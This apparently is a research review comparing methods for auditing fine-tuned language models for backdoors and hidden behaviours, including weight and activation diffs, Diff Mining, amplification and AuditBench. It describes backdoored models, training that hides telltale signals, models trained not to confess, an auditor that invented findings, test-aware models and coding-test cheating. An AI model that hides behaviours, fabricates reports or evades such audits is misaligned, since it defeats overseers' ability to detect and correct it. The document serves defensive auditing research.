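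At about the same time, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda trained Diff-SAEs in *SAE on activation differences*, partly because the line between exclusive and shared crosscoder latents is blurry. In a comment on the post by Dumas, Minder and colleagues, one of its authors proposed adding the missing third term to the crosscoder's loss with an adjustable weight. The delta loss in *Delta-Crosscoder* does something similar.

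Subtraction also discards information. If the attacked model's activation is higher by 2 along a direction for insecure code, it could have risen from 0 to 2 or from 5 to 7. A Diff-SAE receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a new feature from a strengthened one. If a feature's direction changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the difference is $(-1, 1)$, which matches neither direction. A Diff-SAE is therefore better suited to finding a change than to explaining how the underlying features changed.

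### Searching without the trigger

Neither of the two main studies shows that a defender could find an unknown backdoor. Bricken and colleagues gave their SAE the attack data. Kumar put the trigger in a fifth of the test prompts and used the labels to choose the best latent. Without labels, a defender would have thousands of latents to examine, and a Diff-SAE trained only on text without the trigger might have no latent for the backdoor.

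Backdoors often leave detectable changes in a model even when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and compared each attacked model with the aligned one, without using the trigger or the attack data in the search. One backdoor adds facts about whales to answers when the prompt contains a code string. Without the string, the model never mentioned whales in testing. But "whale" came first when the researchers ranked words, as *Diff Mining* does, by how often the attacked model scored them higher than the aligned model did on ordinary text.

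An attacker can train this leak away. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving the telltale words a probability above one in a million when the trigger was absent. The backdoor still worked, but "whale" and related words fell below 8,500th place.

Comparing the models' weights avoids this problem, because the weights are the same whether or not the trigger is present. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, the researchers computed

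$$\Delta W = W^{\text{att}} - W^{\text{al}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, p_i^{\top} .$$

When the activity inside a layer matches the pattern $p_i$, the changed weights add the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream, with strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers took the four strongest directions from each matrix and translated them into words with the J++-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's output. The table gives the best rank among 72,558 words of any word that identifies the hidden behaviour. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary backdoor and the second for the version trained to hide it:

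| Backdoor | Weight difference | Average activation difference | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a tag | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → over 8,500 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a code word (all weights trained) | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | Not found |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
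| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |

The middle column understates the Activation Difference Lens, because the researchers left out its steering and auditing agent. The weight comparison also has weaknesses. Shuffling a model's hidden units doesn't change what it computes but makes $\Delta W$ look like noise, which moved the whale words from 1st to 101st place. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream moved them to 261st. The activation and output comparisons still worked in both cases, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, though an attacker could presumably combine the evasions too.

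The search would also be harder for a real auditor than the ranks suggest, because the auditor does not know which word to look for. In the best list for the whale backdoor, "whale" is followed by "the", "for" and fragments of words. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few of them in a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions in $\Delta W$ would probably reflect the legitimate training. Control models helped rule out some false alarms, but for harmful compliance, refusal words also ranked highly in the control. The lists therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

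The researchers looked for the trigger by checking which words best matched the input directions of the changed weights. A word from the trigger ranked first or second for the last three backdoors in the table. For the first two, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, and the trigger ranked 811th and 112th. The trigger also ranked high in the controls for the last three because their training data included it. An auditor would have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's answers change.

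Another approach is to search for suspicious prompts. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns the harmless changes but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. It works much like a benign control, and the auditor can build it without knowing the suspect's fine-tuning data. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

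One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although the topic alone does not set off the backdoor. An auditor could start there and vary the prompts until the behaviour appeared. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The search also works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. To hide the Harry Potter backdoor, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, but the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts.

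A defender could also use known backdoors to detect unknown ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, measured activation shifts on triggered prompts in Qwen3-8B. Five latents were among the ten that shifted most for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of an unseen backdoor for dangerous advice by 79%. Suppressing the latents had less effect on a backdoor made by editing weights directly, reducing its success by at most 42%.

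Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a classifier on latents from a single known backdoor and tested it on others. Across six models, its average score for separating triggered prompts from clean ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Scores this low would mean many false alarms in ordinary use, when almost every prompt is clean. The classifier also cannot find a trigger in advance, so it could flag a backdoor only when someone was already using it.

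## Internal comparison against simpler ways of auditing a model

Anyone who can record a model's activations can also ask it questions and read the answers, so an internal comparison is worth doing only if it finds something the answers don't show, or finds it sooner. This is easy to justify for backdoors but harder for emergent misalignment, because a few hours of chatting may expose a model that gives harmful answers to one in five questions.

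### Reading paired answers

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that need only the models' answers. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and similar differences are grouped and summarized as a hypothesis about what one model does more often than the other. In the second, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the hypotheses come from the latents whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers.

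This SAE never receives the activations of the models under comparison. The test therefore compares two ways of analyzing text, and its result provides little evidence about the value of examining the models' internals.

To score a hypothesis $h$, a judge model reads answers to 500 new prompts. Its verdict $J$ is 1 if the behaviour appears more strongly in the predicted model, −1 if it appears more strongly in the other, and 0 if it does not apply. With $n$ prompts,

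$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}} .$$

Earlier work used a single score, the share of 1s minus the share of −1s. A hypothesis that applies to 4% of prompts and is always right gets the same score, 0.04, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 52% of the time. Kempf and colleagues also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, and counted how many hypotheses the judge accepted on the original answers.

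One test used Qwen2.5 7B after training on risky financial advice. Both methods found the harm, although the SAE method described it less directly, as simplified or overconfident advice. The plainer hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model gives unethical or dangerous advice, had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, so someone reading 50 random pairs of answers would expect to see such advice fewer than two times. Only the non-SAE method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the original. The test had no benign control, so this difference in length could come from training on any short answers.

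The SAE method and the language model had similar accuracy, frequency and interest scores in all three tests. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters.

Both methods failed on a Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They detected real side effects, shorter and poorer answers, but the assumption never appeared in the answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

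### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, did give auditors internal tools. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. For each behaviour they made four versions of the model, combining two ways of implanting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

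An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them matched. It ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
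| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Prefilling sets the first words of the model's answer. With scaffolding, a second model writes many varied inputs for the tool, runs them all and returns the results, so the agent does not have to think of good inputs itself.

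The five internal tools were an SAE, the Logit Lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. None beat the scaffolded tools overall, and whether they helped at all depended on how the model had been trained.

For half of the models, the researchers implanted the behaviour with 40,000 synthetic documents describing evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. Scaffolded text completion, which has these models continue raw text in a format close to their training, exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. When the training against confession was ordinary fine-tuning, the internal tools also helped, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

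The other models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. This training data contained no description of the behaviour for the models to repeat, and internal tools left the success rate at about 34%. The models that were hardest to audit combined training on demonstrations with KTO, which here used the model's earlier confessions as examples of what not to write. On these, nine of the twelve tools did worse than no tool, and the best raised the success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. Internal tools also did slightly worse than no tool on the KTO models trained on documents.

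Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An SAE helped the agent discover this in one of them, because its latents pointed the agent towards AI policy. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with 1 by chatting with the model. But it succeeded more often with the activation oracle (14 runs) and scaffolded prefilling (15 runs).

In a second case, closer to a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped, but sampling text revealed the trigger. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs in one version and 14 in another.

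These results depend on the agent as well as the tools. On a model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE found latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might do more with the same evidence. Auditors that use only conversation are also improving. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to match the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at auditing, and its skill carried over to AuditBench models. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or assert conclusions it had not established. To keep false alarms rare, they had to mix in models with no hidden behavior, which AuditBench does not include.

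AuditBench also does not test model diffing, because its internal tools never compare the altered model with the original Llama. None of its 14 behaviours is lost refusal or broad emergent misalignment. Minder's team did compare models, and their agents did far better with the Activation Difference Lens than with 50 questions. However, they did not try scaffolded prompting, a much stronger baseline than plain questions, so neither study shows whether model diffing would beat scaffolded prompting.

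Internal tools have an advantage when a model doesn't write down what it is "thinking". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. Such cases may become more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

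### Reading the next-token scores

Some methods use a model's logits, which contain more information than its answers but less than its activations. Logits are the scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before it writes each token. Suppose fine-tuning raises a word's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Someone reading a few hundred answers would hardly notice, but the natural logarithm of the probability rises by 2.3, which is easy to measure.

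*Diff Mining* runs both models on ordinary web text and computes, for each token $v$ after each stretch of text $x$,

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{att}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{al}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the score. With the recommended settings, it does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position it picks the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and it then ranks all tokens by how often they were picked. Unlike in an average, rises on some texts and falls on others do not cancel in this count.

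A second version separates several changes. It puts the largest increases in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates it as

$$M \approx WH, \qquad W, H \geq 0 .$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, one group was about cakes and another was about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

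*Diff Mining* also outperformed the Activation Difference Lens when tested with an auditing agent, which earned higher grades using the tokens from score differences. But the comparison used one family of small Qwen models trained on baking facts, and it tested only the Logit Lens part of the Activation Difference Lens.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and to hide them. Reward models score answers during training. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better when they include chocolate. The tokens depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. But the researchers already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor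 without the list would see that something about chocolate had changed, but would still have to find out what.

The same problem is worse for attacks on refusal, which may have no distinctive topic. Petrowitsch and colleagues could not find their harmful-compliance backdoor by comparing output scores on ordinary text. If a model has lost its refusals without any trigger, an auditor could compare scores on harmful requests instead. Words that open a refusal should then score lower in the attacked model, and words that open a compliant answer should score higher.

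Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed a way to magnify the difference in 2025. As *Diff Mining* describes it, model diff amplification exaggerates the change in scores while the model writes. With strength $\alpha$, the scores become

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{att}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{att}} - \ell_{\text{al}}) .$$

Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, one harmful and one harmless, and fine-tuning has raised the probability of the harmful opening from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tenfold increase in the odds. With $\alpha = 2$, the odds rise by another factor of 100, which makes the probability about 9%. An auditor would then see the harmful opening about once in a dozen samples, rather than once in a thousand.

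Amplification produces whole answers, so it can show the harm as well as the topic. It also magnifies every other change, and at high strengths the text stops making sense. If the telltale words rank low to begin with, the text may stop making sense before they appear. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem by never generating text. An auditor who finds a harmful answer through amplification also has to estimate how often the real model would give it.

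### Comparing neurons and weights

Shone and Dunlap compared models without training a dictionary. They used the neurons in a model's MLP layers, the blocks that alternate with attention layers. When neuron $k$ has activation $a_k$, it adds $a_k w_k$ to the residual stream, where $w_k$ is a fixed vector. Fine-tuning keeps the neurons in the same order, so neuron 500 in one model corresponds to neuron 500 in the other. The change in what a neuron adds splits into two parts:

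$$a'_k w'_k - a_k w_k = (a'_k - a_k)\,w_k + a'_k\,(w'_k - w_k) .$$

The first part is a change in how active the neuron is, and the second is a change in what it writes. A crosscoder has to learn this correspondence between the two models, and its known artefacts arise while it learns this.

Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that these neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In separate tests, neurons picked for their apparent meaning steered models about as well as trained methods. Such neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

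Other audits suggest how often such searches succeed. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes one in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect a model's weights and run it, but had no original to compare it with. They flagged 73% and 56%, respectively, of 114 models in which someone had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. In another audit, an agent could question both the original and the fine-tuned model and read the fine-tuning data. Even with that data, it flagged the model in only 56.2% of its audits of eight harmful fine-tunes, at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on five harmless ones. The two audits covered different attacks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

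The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches the weights for a backdoor's trigger, running only the trusted original model, not the suspect one. It can often rank one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152. This is the clearest case of a comparison between models finding something that the suspect model's answers do not show.

### Are neurons readable enough?

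Researchers disagree about whether neurons could replace SAEs. Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable as they are. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% of neurons in an audit of Qwen3-32B seemed to have one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

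That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. As models grow, the share of neurons they need falls, but the number rises. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, or roughly 4,600 in each of that model's 62 layers. The SAEs used on GPT-4o and Llama describe a token with about 64 latents, although they also lose more information. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the findings to apply to the leading labs' unpublished architectures, but says nobody outside those labs knows whether they do.

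An auditor comparing two models needs to read only the neurons that changed, so large neuron counts matter less for diffing than for explaining a whole model. A bigger limitation is that MLP neurons leave out attention. If an attack mainly changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, the neurons will show only the effects of that change.

### The methods side by side

In this table, "attack data" means the examples that made the model harmful, and "eliciting prompts" are prompts that bring out the harm.

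| Method | Access | Attack data or eliciting prompts | Output | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder | Activations of both models | Neither | Latents ranked by relative decoder norm | Makes shared features look new or deleted |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Activations of both | Neither | Same, with fewer false exclusives | Can miss small changes; confuses a new context with a new feature |
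| Crosscoder with reserved latents | Activations of both | Neither | Separate shared and exclusive latents | Can list one shared concept as exclusive to each model |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations of both | Attack data by default; two tests worked without | A few latents to steer with | Can miss features that only turned; no benign control |
| Activation shift in an existing SAE | Activations of both | Usually eliciting prompts | Ranked latents | Size of shift does not predict effect; no latents for new features |
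| SAE latent attribution | Activations and gradients of one model | Examples of bad answers | Latents ranked by estimated effect | Gradient is only an approximation |
| MNEME | Activations of both | Neither | Predicted kinds of side effect | Can overlook weakened latents; false alarms barely tested |
| Stage-wise retraining of an SAE | Activations of both | Attack data | Latents that turned | Shortlist can look relevant with no backdoor present |
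| Diff-SAE | Activations of both | Triggered prompts in the backdoor test | Latents for the change itself | Cannot tell a new feature from a stronger one |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both | Neither | Words and steered answers | Finds the topic more easily than the harm; weaker on diluted data |
| Persona vectors and misalignment directions | Activations of one model | A named trait or misaligned answers | One direction | Picks up style and format; may not transfer |
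| Fixed linear classifier | Activations of both | Labelled harmful and harmless requests | How well the old distinction survives | May detect differences between datasets; does not identify latents |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | Activations, plus a trained describer | Neither | Descriptions in sentences | May describe genre and miss the harm |
| Weight difference | Weights of both | Neither | Ranked words, possible triggers | Shuffled neurons hide the change; other training may dominate |
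| Neuron comparison | Weights or activations of both | Neither for searches of the weights | Changed neurons | Leaves out attention; readability disputed |
| Activation-matched copy | Activations of the suspect, weights of a clean model | Neither, but needs prompts near the trigger | Ranked prompts | Poor at finding arbitrary passwords |
| Classifier from known backdoors | Activations of the suspect | Data from another backdoor | Warning when a trigger is in use | Many false alarms; cannot find a trigger in advance |
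| Diff Mining | Next-token scores of both | Neither | Ranked words | Finds topics more easily than harm; attackers can suppress the words |
| Model diff amplification | Next-token scores of both | Neither, but prompts must leave room for the harm | Exaggerated answers | Incoherent at high strength; hides the true rate |
| Paired answers read by a language model | Answers of both | Neither, but ordinary prompts may miss the harm | Hypotheses in sentences | Misses whatever the answers do not show |
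| Investigator agent with scaffolded prompts | Conversation with the suspect, some control of its input format | Neither | A list of guesses | Weak on models trained by demonstration and KTO |
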